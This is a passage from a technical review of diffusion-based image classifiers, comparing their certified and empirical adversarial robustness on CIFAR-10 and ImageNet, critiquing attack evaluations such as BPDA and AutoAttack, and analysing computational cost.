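Because the defender cannot count the votes of infinitely many copies, they take a sample of N and use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a lower limit on the true share, with a fixed risk that the limit is too high. Chen and colleagues set that risk at the usual 0.001. Following earlier work, they set p_B to 1 − p_A instead of estimating it, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

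Even if all N votes agree, the lower limit is only 0.001^(1/N), which puts a cap on the radius:

| Number of votes | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

Sample size matters even for radii below the cap. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.75 requires a proven share of 99.87%. To reach it, a classifier can lose at most three of 10,000 votes to other classes, but about a hundred of 100,000, which is about three times the proportion.

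The choice p_B = 1 − p_A also lowers the certified radius, because it treats all the losing votes as if they went to a single other class. If a class has 45% of the votes and no other has more than 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5, while the simplified one gives no certified radius. This happens more often with a thousand classes than with ten, and Chen and colleagues expect it makes their ImageNet results in particular too low.

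### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The main points of comparison are two earlier diffusion-based methods. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) cleans each noisy copy with one pass through a diffusion model and passes it to an ordinary classifier. *DensePure* (2023) cleans each copy with the full reverse process, repeats this with different random draws, and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers. At larger radii, the strongest method without a diffusion model was Boosting (Horváth, Mueller and colleagues, 2021), which combines several networks trained on noisy images.

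The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 from the comparison by Chen and colleagues. "Levels" is the number of noise levels at which a noisy-image classifier evaluates its score.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 73.8 | 56.2 | 41.6 | 31.0 |
| DensePure | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
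| Denoise, then Diffusion Classifier | 68.8 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| EPNDC, 100 levels | 77.4 | 60.0 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| APNDC, 100 levels | 80.7 | 68.8 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
| APNDC, 1,000 levels | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

APNDC with 1,000 levels is clearly ahead at the two smallest radii. Chen and colleagues report leads of 5.6, 6.1 and 4.1 percentage points over the previous best at the first three radii, but they calculate these leads relative to DensePure. In their own table, Boosting is the previous best at 0.75, so the lead there is only 2.1 points, and at 1.0 Boosting is ahead by 0.6 points.

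APNDC was tested on 512 images, so each of its figures has a standard error of about two percentage points. The leads at radii 0.25 and 0.5 are probably real, but the ranking at the two larger radii could easily change with a different set of images. The figures for earlier methods come from their own papers, so the comparison is not a paired test on the same images.

Other differences put APNDC at a disadvantage. It used 10,000 votes per image, a tenth of the number that Chen and colleagues give for the baselines. This disadvantage is greatest at larger radii, where the vote must be almost unanimous. DensePure and Carlini and colleagues also used classifiers trained with extra data from ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs. APNDC used only one diffusion model, which others had already trained on CIFAR-10.

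APNDC's better results could come from a better diffusion model rather than a better classifier. To check this, Chen and colleagues repeated the method of Carlini and colleagues with EDM and a wide residual network as the classifier. This rerun certified 76.6%, 59.8% and 41.0% at the first three radii. They call these results nearly identical to the original ones, though the first two figures are about three points higher. APNDC still leads the rerun by 5.6 points at a radius of 0.25 and 10.9 at 0.5, so the diffusion model accounts for at most a small part of its lead.

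Each entry in the table uses whichever of three noise levels (σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0) works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. A defender has to choose one σ before knowing how large the attack will be. For APNDC with 1,000 levels, the version used for the first three entries labels 91.2% of unaltered images correctly, but the version used for the last labels only 77.3% correctly. The last entry needs a higher σ because 10,000 votes at σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.80.

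### Averaging or better weights?

EPNDC's main results all use 100 noise levels, so the fair comparison is with APNDC at the same number. The two are almost equally accurate on unaltered images, at 89.1% and 89.5%. APNDC's certified accuracy is higher by 3.3 percentage points at a radius of 0.25, 8.8 at 0.5 and 15.1 at 0.75. At 0.75, EPNDC certifies fewer images than simply denoising and then using the Diffusion Classifier.

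The experiments don't show how much of this lead comes from averaging over re-noised copies and how much from EPNDC's poor loss weight.

The pattern across radii fits the idea that EPNDC depends too much on chance. Suppose its random draws make it mislabel 1% of an image's noisy copies, and it would otherwise label them all correctly. At σ = 0.25, the certified radius is then at most 0.58, so the image is still certified at 0.25 and 0.5 but not at 0.75. If the draws cause only 0.1% of the copies to be mislabeled, the limit rises to 0.77. Averaging reduces this randomness, so it should help most at large radii, where the vote must be nearly unanimous.

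APNDC seems to have the same problem to a lesser degree. Increasing the number of levels from 100 to 1,000, which also means ten times as many random draws, added 1.5 points at a radius of 0.25 and 3.7 points at 0.75.

The weight probably also accounts for part of the lead, because the EPNDC in the table still used the lower noise levels, which reduced its accuracy. Running EPNDC with many more draws at each level would help separate this effect from chance. If its certified accuracy at 0.75 rose to APNDC's, chance would be the main cause of the lead, but if it stayed near 36%, the cause would be the weight or some other difference in the scores.

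### ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels

Chen and colleagues had no class-conditional diffusion model for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, so they used 512 test images reduced to 64 by 64. Scoring all thousand classes for every vote would take too long, so they cut the number of votes to 1,000 and had APNDC discard unlikely classes early.

Carlini and colleagues' method, DensePure and the classifiers trained on noisy images had no published code for this resolution, so Chen and colleagues retrained all of these baselines using ResNet-50 networks. For the two diffusion-based methods, they enlarged the images to 256 by 256 before classification. The second-to-last row shows the best result at each radius among four methods that train the classifier to withstand noise.

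| Method | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 37.5 | 30.7 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| DensePure | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |
| Best classifier trained on noisy images | 37.4 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 17.0 |
| APNDC | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |

APNDC leads by 6.8 to 11.1 points even though it used a tenth as many votes as the others. These leads are larger than on CIFAR-10, but the baselines are weaker. The training code ran with default settings meant for full-size ImageNet, and the diffusion-based methods did not have the large classifiers and extra data that had helped them elsewhere. Chen and colleagues observe that, under these conditions, denoising methods no longer beat methods that train on noisy images. A stronger network behind the denoiser might narrow the gap.

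These figures also can't be compared directly with results for full-size ImageNet. Enlarging an image from 64 to 256 pixels a side gives it sixteen times as many values, so the ℓ2 norm of the same visible change is about four times as large. A radius of 1.0 on the small image therefore corresponds to roughly 4 on the large one.

### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

The closest later comparison is *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), which also certifies by randomized smoothing with 10,000 votes. Its largest improvement on the method of Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10 is 6.4 points, at a radius of 0.5. Adding this to the 56.2% in the table above would give about 63%, compared with APNDC's 70.7%. At a radius of 0.75, it falls behind Boosting, which APNDC slightly exceeds. The starting figure may differ between papers, but these comparisons give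 no reason to think the newer method has overtaken APNDC on CIFAR-10. Its main advantage is that it takes about as much computation to run as smoothing without a diffusion model.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher numbers on CIFAR-10, with 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 82.0% at 1.0. These radii are in the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to all the values. An ℓ1 limit allows far fewer perturbations than an ℓ2 limit of the same size, so any image certified at an ℓ2 radius is also certified at the same ℓ1 radius, but not the reverse. APNDC's results therefore imply at least 70.7% and 38.2% at these ℓ1 radii. The newer method is well ahead of those figures, but its ℓ1 results do not show how it would do under the ℓ2 limit. It also calculates the effect of noise from a locally linear approximation of the network, so the strength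 of its guarantee depends on how it controls the approximation error.

Some newer work could improve APNDC's certificates or its base classifier. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) develops new confidence intervals for the vote shares, again with 10,000 votes and a risk of 0.001. They are meant to be strong at large perturbations, like one existing method, and at small ones, like Clopper–Pearson. Since they use only the votes, a defender could apply them to APNDC without changing the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* finds that certified accuracy improves when the classifier that receives the denoised image is trained to handle errors in the estimated noise. APNDC has no such classifier, but its scores depend on a denoised image, so similar errors could affect them.

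*Dual Randomized Smoothing* addresses the need to use the same noise level for every image. Safely choosing the level for each image would help APNDC, whose clean accuracy drops by about fourteen points when it uses the noise level required for a radius of 1.0.

*LipNeXt* (2026) returns to the first kind of guarantee, with networks designed to have a known Lipschitz constant. Its certificates are deterministic, whereas a smoothed certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically kept below 0.1% per image. *LipNeXt* argues that even this risk is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. This objection applies fully to APNDC. The Lipschitz theorem for the Diffusion Classifier avoids it in principle, but in practice the classifier estimates its scores from random draws, so its certificates need a confidence limit too.

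## Defending against attacks without a guarantee

The certificates cover only small ℓ2 perturbations, so testing a diffusion classifier under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or against StAdv, requires attacking it. In the single-model paper, Chen and colleagues report 35.94% robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit for the plain Diffusion Classifier and 75.67% for the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), which adjusts the image before classifying it. The 35.94% figure is more trustworthy because RDC's adjustment is hard to attack properly.

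### The ideal classifier

Chen and colleagues began with the ideal denoiser for a finite set of images, which returns a weighted average of the stored images of a class. The weights s_i add up to 1, so the denoiser's error is the weighted average of the differences between the input and the stored images. The class score becomes

f_y(x) = −E[ (1/σ_t²) ‖Σ s_i (x − x⁽ⁱ⁾)‖² ], with s_i proportional to exp(−‖x + σ_t ε − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖²/2σ_t²)

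where the sum runs over the stored images of class y and the average is over noise levels and noise draws. The factor 1/σ_t² appears because they measure the error in the predicted noise, not in the clean image. At low noise levels the nearest stored image has almost all the weight, and these levels also have the largest factor. The classifier therefore behaves much like a nearest-neighbour rule, choosing the class that contains the stored image closest to the input.

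This classifier kept its 100% robust accuracy because its stored set included the clean original of every attacked image. In the line example, suppose the stored set has one plus value, 0.3, and one minus value, −0.6. If an attacker moves 0.3 to −0.1, the input is 0.4 from the plus value and 0.5 from the minus value, so the classifier still labels it plus. A classifier using the exact densities of the two classes would change its answer, as it did earlier. Storing the answers can therefore give more robustness than using the true distribution. A fairer version would store only the training images. It would probably label few test images correctly even without an attack, since raw pixel distance is a poor guide to a photograph's content.

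The trained model's denoising loss on attacked images is larger than the ideal model's, but this does not explain why the trained model is less robust. Its loss would also be larger on clean test images, because the ideal model has stored those too. The next step needs a comparison of the trained model's losses on attacked and clean images, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

*CLIPure* (2025) used EDM to estimate the likelihood of 512 ImageNet images before and after an attack on CLIP, and the two sets of estimates were hard to tell apart. Because the attack targeted CLIP, it may have altered the images differently than an attack on the diffusion model itself would have. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that attacked images have noticeably lower likelihoods.

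### Raising the likelihood before classifying

RDC modifies an attacked image to move it back to where the diffusion model's estimates are reliable. Ideally it would lower the denoising loss under the true class, but that class is unknown, so it lowers the loss computed without a class label. Chen and colleagues call this step likelihood maximization.

1. Draw one noise level and one sample of noise, add the noise to the current image, and compute the gradient of the class-free denoising loss with respect to that image.
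2. Divide the gradient by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, and subtract the result from a running total called the momentum.
3. Move the image by 0.1 times the momentum, then pull back any value that is more than 8/255 from the original input.
4. Repeat until there have been five moves, and classify the result with the Diffusion Classifier.

The RDC experiments can't have used the printed step size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so after division by the ℓ1 norm, the gradient's entries have an average absolute value of 1/3,072. Even if all five gradients agreed, the image would move by only 0.0005 per value on average, an eighth of one brightness step. The limit of 8/255 would then almost never matter, but the experiments show that it does. The code may divide by the average absolute value instead, in which case the first step would already take most values to the limit. Anyone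 who reimplements RDC should check this in the code.

Raising the likelihood adds no information about the class. In the line example with equal spreads, the class-free density has peaks near +1 and −1 and a valley at zero. If an attack moves a value from 0.3 to −0.1, raising its likelihood moves it towards the peak near −1, further from 0.3. With exact likelihoods, this step never changes a label in this example. It can only help a classifier that makes mistakes where images are rare.

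Suppose each "image" has a second value, v, that is close to zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.05. This value carries no information about the class, but a flawed network adds 10v to the log odds for plus. A clean image with a first value of 0.5 and v = 0 has log odds of 4. An attacker who can move each value by 0.4 changes them to 0.1 and −0.4. The exact log odds are still positive, at 0.8, but the flawed network computes −3.2 and classifies the image as minus. Raising the likelihood pulls v strongly back towards zero and pushes the first value up. If this step can move each value by only 0.1, the network's log odds rise to −1.4 and the image is still misclassified. If the step can move each value by 0.4, the network classifies the image correctly.

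A large budget is also risky because the class-free density can rise towards the wrong class. If the plus class has a spread of 0.25 and the minus class has a spread of 0.5, the odds are 2 to 1 that a value of 0.25 belongs to the minus class. But the density rises towards the tall, narrow peak of the plus class, and a move of just over 0.04 takes the value across the boundary.

Chen and colleagues saw both effects on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, where robust accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the budget. They chose 8/255, which equals the attacker's ℓ∞ limit, so the clean original is always within the budget. A defender who did not know the attacker's limit could not choose the budget this way.

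### Results on CIFAR-10

The comparison covers 512 test images. The adversarially trained networks are ordinary classifiers trained on attacked images, which here included images generated by EDM. The purification method DiffPure also relies on an ordinary classifier. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
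| Adversarial training against ℓ2 | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 |
| DiffPure, less noise | 90.97 | 44.53 | 72.65 | 12.89 |
| DiffPure, more noise | 87.50 | 40.62 | 75.59 | 12.89 |
| Likelihood step, then ordinary classifier | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
| Diffusion Classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |

RDC's lead over adversarial training under the ℓ∞ limit is 4.77 percentage points, or about 24 images. Each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the lead is uncertain. Under the ℓ2 limit, the network trained against ℓ2 attacks does better than RDC, but RDC is within three points of the best result. RDC therefore does well under both limits, while each adversarially trained network trails the other by at least 15 points under the limit it was not trained for. In exchange, RDC loses a few points of clean accuracy.

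These RDC figures come from a fast version that scores all classes in one pass. The slower version, which runs the network once per class, reached 80.07% and 84.76% under the two limits.

The diffusion-based methods appear to do even better against StAdv, but these results deserve more suspicion. The Diffusion Classifier's accuracy is 93.55% with and without the attack. Yet the same classifier loses most of its accuracy to an ℓ∞ attack, and StAdv makes the adversarially trained networks misclassify nearly all the images they had classified correctly. The Diffusion Classifier may be immune to StAdv, or the attack, which ran for 100 steps under a bound of 0.05, may never have found a useful direction. Raising the bound until the attack succeeded would help to distinguish these explanations, since an attack that still fails when it can distort the image beyond recognition is not working. Chen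 and colleagues report no such check.

RDC also led on other datasets, as it did in the ℓ∞ column, but the samples were smaller. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, RDC correctly classified 53.12% of 128 images under the same limit, while the best adversarially trained network correctly classified 42.67%. On Restricted ImageNet, a version with nine broad classes, RDC led 58.40% to 56.64% under a limit of 4/255, a difference of fewer than five images out of 256.

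### How DiffPure lost its robustness

The history of DiffPure is a reason for caution about all such tables. DiffPure adds a fixed level of noise to an attacked image, which should mask the attacker's change, and then runs the reverse process to produce a clean picture. The original evaluation put its robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit at about 71%. An attacker needs the gradient of the whole calculation, which includes around a hundred denoising steps, and storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. The original evaluation saved memory with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient from a second numerical solution instead of stored results. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) objected that these gradients depend on the quality of the numerical solver, and that nobody had properly compared attacks that use the full gradient.

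Chen and colleagues computed the exact gradient using gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the rest. They also averaged each gradient over ten random runs of the defence, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). With 200 steps of projected gradient descent, they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53% under the ℓ∞ limit and from 80.60% to 75.59% under the ℓ2 limit. *ADBM* (2024) reported 45.83% under the ℓ∞ limit using its own attack.

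The original evaluation used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that need no manual tuning. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) questions AutoAttack's reliability for these defences. It used projected gradient descent with exact gradients instead, and DiffPure and a similar method did worse than originally claimed. AutoAttack is probably less reliable here because its main attack adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is improving, which is hard to judge when the defence gives a different loss on every run. However, most of these re-evaluations changed both the gradients and the attack, so they do not show how much each change contributed to the fall in performance.

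In a separate comparison in the single-model paper, DiffPure's robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit is 53.52%, nine points higher than in the main table. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. They write that they followed the evaluation procedure of the main experiments, where they reported AutoAttack results for every method except DiffPure. If they used AutoAttack on DiffPure in this comparison, it missed attacks that their stronger procedure had found.

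Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, examined where DiffPure's remaining robustness comes from. On CIFAR-10, they found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, increasing the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. The defence's own random draws affected the output about 170 times as much as changes to the input did. Those draws make the attacker's gradients misleading, and averaging over many runs did not fully correct them.

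When Yuezhang and Wei held the random draws fixed, however, the diffusion model compressed inputs spread over a radius of about 1.0 into a radius of 0.24. They regard this compression as the source of genuine robustness, and attribute any robustness that disappears when the attacker knows the random draws to a weakness of the attack. They cite an evaluation by Liu and colleagues in which controlling the randomness lowered DiffPure's original figure to 16.8%, so by their standard most of that figure reflected a weak attack.

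An attacker who knows the draws may be unrealistic, because a defender can draw fresh noise after receiving the image. The attacker then has to find one change that works for most draws. But if such a change exists and current attacks fail to find it, the defence will look secure until somebody improves the attack. Testing with fixed noise that the attacker knows gives a pessimistic figure that depends less on the attacker's skill. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses this kind of test for its own deterministic purification method, giving the attacker the random number generator and its seed.

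### How hard the attacks on RDC were

An attacker can use ordinary gradient attacks on the plain Diffusion Classifier by differentiating its denoising loss directly. RDC's likelihood step already uses a gradient, so differentiating through it takes second derivatives, and five such steps needed more memory than Chen and colleagues had. Their main attack therefore used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the full defence to classify the image but computes the gradient as if the likelihood step had returned its input unchanged.

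They could check this shortcut with exact gradients only for a version of RDC with a single likelihood step. Its robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with BPDA, a difference of two images, so for one step the approximation barely weakens the attack. The exact-gradient figure is well above the plain classifier's 35.94%, which is good evidence that the step helps. But it is slightly below the 70.90% of the best adversarially trained network, so RDC's lead depends on the version that the paper did not attack with exact gradients.

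The agreement for one step may not hold for five, because each step depends on the result of the one before and BPDA ignores how the steps respond to the input. The four extra steps raised robust accuracy by almost six percentage points under this attack. That gain could be partly real and partly due to the attacker's gradient becoming less accurate as steps are added.

Chen and colleagues tried two attacks designed for a likelihood-based defence. One searches for images that are misclassified but also have a low class-free denoising loss, so that the likelihood step will change them little. It adds the denoising loss to the classification loss with a weight of 0, 1 or 10, and counts as successful if any of the three works. Under this attack, RDC's robust accuracy was 77.54%, which they take to mean that the attack is no more effective than BPDA.

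That result is strange, though. With a weight of 0 the attack uses only the classification loss, so the best of the three runs should do about as well as the main attack, yet it broke about ten fewer images. Random variation or differences in which parts of AutoAttack each evaluation used could explain some of the gap. Either way, an attack that does worse than its simplest component is weak evidence about whether low-loss adversarial images exist.

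The other attack alters the image to match the class scores of a clean picture from a different class. RDC scored 90.04% against it, one image more than its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The attack had no measurable effect, although BPDA had changed the label from correct to wrong for about 14 of every 100 images. Adding the usual classification losses lowered accuracy to 86.72%, still far above the result under BPDA. Both special attacks were therefore weaker than the default attack, which alone gives a useful upper bound on RDC's robustness.

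They also tested whether RDC had the spoiled gradients that had made many early defences look robust. They computed the gradient ten times for each of 100 images. The average cosine similarity between the results was about 98%, where 100% means that all the gradients point the same way. DiffPure's gradients were more than 640 times as random. RDC's accuracy under attack, measured on only 64 images, was 68.75% whether the attack averaged the gradient over one, five or ten draws. The gradients were also about the same size as those of adversarially trained networks, so they were not vanishing.

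These checks rule out randomness and vanishing as problems with the gradient, but they don't show that the gradient was correct, since a wrong gradient can also be repeatable. If the checks used BPDA, the paper's default, the gradient omits the derivative of the likelihood step.

Like RDC, *CLIPure* raises an estimated likelihood by gradient steps before classifying, but it works on CLIP's internal representation of the image. The paper first reported 88.0% and 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit for its two versions. A correction now in the paper explains that the attack software had not been set to compute second derivatives, so the attack used an incomplete gradient without any warning. One version fell to 3.32% under an attack that uses no gradients. The other resisted that attack but fell to 0.1% under BPDA.

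This example also counts in RDC's favour, because RDC's main figure was obtained with the same attack that finally broke CLIPure. According to the correction, RDC's use of BPDA avoids the mistake. *CLIPure*'s comparison table lists RDC at 75.7% and 82.0%, but these are the original figures rounded to one decimal place, so they were probably copied rather than independently measured.

In the best control experiment in the single-model paper, Chen and colleagues trained the fast version of the diffusion network to label images directly instead of removing noise. It labelled 82.48% of unaltered test images correctly, but their attack reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. This network had the same shape as the denoising one and was used with the same kind of random noise, so the noise alone does not stop the attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that denoising forces a network to learn features that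 survive disturbance. Their description does not make clear whether the test included the likelihood step, so the experiment supports the robustness of the plain diffusion classifier more clearly than that of RDC.

### Randomness in the likelihood step

At each iteration, RDC's likelihood step uses the gradient at one random noise level. Averaging over all levels would give a more accurate gradient of the same loss. Chen and colleagues tested both methods, pairing each with an ordinary classifier and with the slower Diffusion Classifier.

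| Likelihood step | Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all levels | Ordinary | 95.04 | 2.34 | 12.5 |
| One random level | Ordinary | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 |
| Average over all levels | Diffusion Classifier | 93.16 | 73.24 | 80.27 |
| One random level | Diffusion Classifier | 88.18 | 80.07 | 84.76 |

The more accurate likelihood step gives the ordinary classifier almost no protection. Nearly all the apparent robustness comes from choosing the noise level at random, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that higher likelihood protects the image. Chen and colleagues explain that the random choice in effect averages the classifier's answer over many slightly different images, which smooths out the small regions where attacks succeed. They deny that the randomness merely hides weaknesses from the attacker, since they had averaged gradients over 100 draws. However,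 Yuezhang and Wei found that such averaging does not fully correct the gradients of DiffPure, which makes this reply less convincing, though they did not study the likelihood step.

The Diffusion Classifier fares better. With the averaged step, it keeps 73.24% accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit, about twice its accuracy without any step. Choosing the noise level at random adds only seven points, so if RDC's robustness is overstated, random noise levels are unlikely to be the main cause. The approximate gradient is still the bigger concern, because BPDA also ignores the averaged step.

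*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) should make that doubt easier to settle. It computes exact gradients through repeated random purification steps, using memory that does not grow with the number of steps. It covers defences based on energy-based models, which, like RDC, clean an image by following gradients, so it probably extends to RDC's five steps. Running such an attack once with fresh noise and once with noise known to the attacker would show how much of the 75.67% holds up.

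There is also evidence that AutoAttack can be misleading for classifiers built on diffusion models, not only for purification. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of a frozen diffusion model. These classifiers are discriminative and do not estimate p(x|y), but they do add noise to the input. One of them kept 56% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 44% under APGD, one of AutoAttack's component attacks, and 39% under plain projected gradient descent. The full set of attacks should never do worse than one of its members, so the 56% is too high. Huang and colleagues found that the method's robust accuracy drops substantially when the attacker averages over the noise. With the noise fixed, they still found these features more robust to small perturbations than those of a normally trained network,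 though not competitive without adversarial training.

### Larger images, text-to-image models and natural corruptions

The likelihood step performs much worse on full ImageNet. In *CLIPure*'s comparison, an ordinary classifier kept 18.7% accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 when the step, using EDM, was applied first, compared with 59.6% for the best adversarially trained network. It is unclear whether the faulty software setting also affected the 18.7% figure. If it did, the true figure is lower still, because a broken attack can only make a defence look stronger. The result does not cover RDC as a whole, because RDC follows the step with a Diffusion Classifier, which gained more from the step on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary classifier did.

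Published claims about text-to-image models conflict. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports excellent robustness under AutoAttack for a Diffusion Classifier built from Stable Diffusion, even without further training, and better results after tuning the model on labelled images. *CLIPure* lists an unprotected Stable Diffusion classifier with 87.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 38.8% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 limit and 0.0% under the ℓ∞ limit. A weak attack could not have reduced accuracy to zero, so this result deserves more weight if the classifier was set up well. It might, for example, have used few noise levels, and Chen and colleagues found that this damages robust accuracy but barely affects clean accuracy.

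Stable Diffusion may also have a weakness that EDM lacks. It compresses the image with an ordinary encoder network and adds noise only to the resulting code, so an attacker can target the encoder with changes that no noise masks. Schott and colleagues discarded the encoders of their digit models at test time to prevent this kind of attack.

Other diffusion classifiers have moved away from likelihood. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes IDC, a 2025 method by Mei and colleagues that turns an input photograph into one of a set of easily distinguished label images. It reports that IDC needs less computation and is more robust than earlier approaches. IDC translates between images instead of comparing denoising errors, so any success it has is little evidence of whether p(x|y) protects a classifier.

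A classifier that resists attacks may still fail on images degraded by bad weather or a poor camera. Chen and colleagues measured EDM's likelihood estimates on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10 that Zimmermann and colleagues had used. The estimates separated clean images from those with Gaussian noise or blur, but hardly from those with fog or frost. If the model assigns a foggy image as high a likelihood as a clear one, raising the image's likelihood won't necessarily remove the fog.

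## What the calculation costs and how it is reduced

A diffusion classifier runs its network once for every class at every noise level. With ten classes and 1,000 levels, it needs 10,000 network evaluations to label one image, while an ordinary classifier needs one. Computing a certificate multiplies the number of evaluations by the number of votes.

### Counting evaluations

In the single-model paper, Chen and colleagues timed several defences on one 3090 graphics card. In the table, K is the number of classes, T is the number of noise levels, and 5 is the number of moves in RDC's likelihood step.

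| Method | Network evaluations | Seconds per CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 1 | 0.01 |
| DiffPure, less noise | 101 | 0.60 |
| Diffusion Classifier | K × T | 9.76 |
| RDC, likelihood step averaged over all levels | 5T + K × T | 12.26 |
| RDC, likelihood step at one random level | 5 + K × T | 9.86 |
| RDC with multi-head diffusion | 5 + T | 1.43 |

The Diffusion Classifier takes almost a thousand times as long as the adversarially trained network. RDC's likelihood step adds only 0.10 seconds when each update uses one random noise level.

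The certification paper says that certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 10⁸ evaluations with 100 levels and 10⁹ with 1,000. Both totals look ten times too high. Chen and colleagues multiply votes, levels and classes, which gives 10,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁷ and 10,000 × 1,000 × 10 = 10⁸. Their totals would be right for the 100,000 votes that earlier work used. If the 9.76 seconds in the table cover 1,000 levels, the 10,000 votes for a certificate with that many levels take about 27 hours.

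They also write that DensePure needs four times as many evaluations as their method with 100 levels. On ImageNet, they count 400 evaluations per DensePure vote. If the same number applies to CIFAR-10, a DensePure vote takes fewer evaluations than an APNDC vote, which takes 1,000, and DensePure needs more in total only because it uses ten times as many votes.

ImageNet requires much more computation because it has a thousand classes. With 100 levels and 1,000 votes, a certificate for one image takes 10⁸ evaluations, or about 3 million seconds (35 days) on one card. Certifying all 512 test images would take nearly 50 years.

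The amount of computation also makes robustness harder to measure, because an attack has to repeat the whole prediction and compute its gradient at every step. Huang and colleagues point out that the computation needed for each class makes a full evaluation on a dataset such as ImageNet impractical.

### The same noisy image for every class

The cheapest saving is to give every class the same noisy image at each level, instead of drawing new noise for each class. Each score is still as noisy as before, but the classifier only needs the difference between scores. For two classes a and b,

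Var(S_a − S_b) = Var(S_a) + Var(S_b) − 2 Cov(S_a, S_b)

Using the same noise for every class reduces the variance of the difference between two classes' scores. A noise sample that makes the image hard to reconstruct usually does so for every class, so the scores rise and fall together. If both scores have variance v and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2v(1 − ρ). Separate noise gives ρ = 0, so a correlation of 0.99 makes this variance a hundred times smaller.

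Sharing noise between classes does not always help. In the line example, with a clean value of 0.5, spreads of 0.5 and noise level 0.5, sharing raises the variance of the difference from 0.17 to 0.25. The clean value lies between the two class means, so noise that improves one reconstruction tends to worsen the other.

Many values in a photograph carry little information about its class. The example can imitate this with 3,071 added values, each with mean 0 and spread 0.5 in both classes, and each equal to 0 in the clean image. If the two classes share the same noise, the errors on these values are identical and cancel. With separate noise they do not cancel, and the variance of the difference rises from 0.25 to 48. The table shows how often the total error is then lower for the wrong class, with perfect denoisers.

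| Draws at noise level 0.5 | Separate noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 16% |
| 8 | 42% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | practically 0% |

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that shared noise let them use as few as eight levels without losing clean accuracy, which reduces a prediction from 10,000 evaluations to 80. In the single-model paper, sharing noise between classes had improved neither accuracy nor robustness, apparently because that paper used all the levels. The last row of the table shows why sharing noise has little left to improve when all the levels are used.

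The two papers differ on using fewer levels without sharing. The single-model paper reports no obvious loss of clean accuracy, but the certification paper says the same approach is ineffective because of the variance. They may have reduced the number of levels by different amounts.

### Fewer levels under attack

Clean accuracy was a poor guide to robust accuracy when Chen and colleagues reduced the number of levels in the plain Diffusion Classifier. In the single-model paper, they attacked the reduced classifier on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy fell significantly whether they kept only the first levels or evenly spaced ones, while clean accuracy hardly changed. They attribute the fall to the score no longer following the log-likelihood closely when it is computed from few levels.

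Evenly spaced levels still approximate the same sum, so their main weakness is probably random error. An attacked image that the classifier still labels correctly often has a small margin, so a random error too small to affect a clean image can change the attacked image's label. Shared noise should reduce this effect.

Sharing noise between classes would not help if the problem is that the attacker has fewer noisy images on which to fool the network, because sharing does not change the number of noise levels. A change that misleads the network at eight noise levels may fail at most of the other 992.

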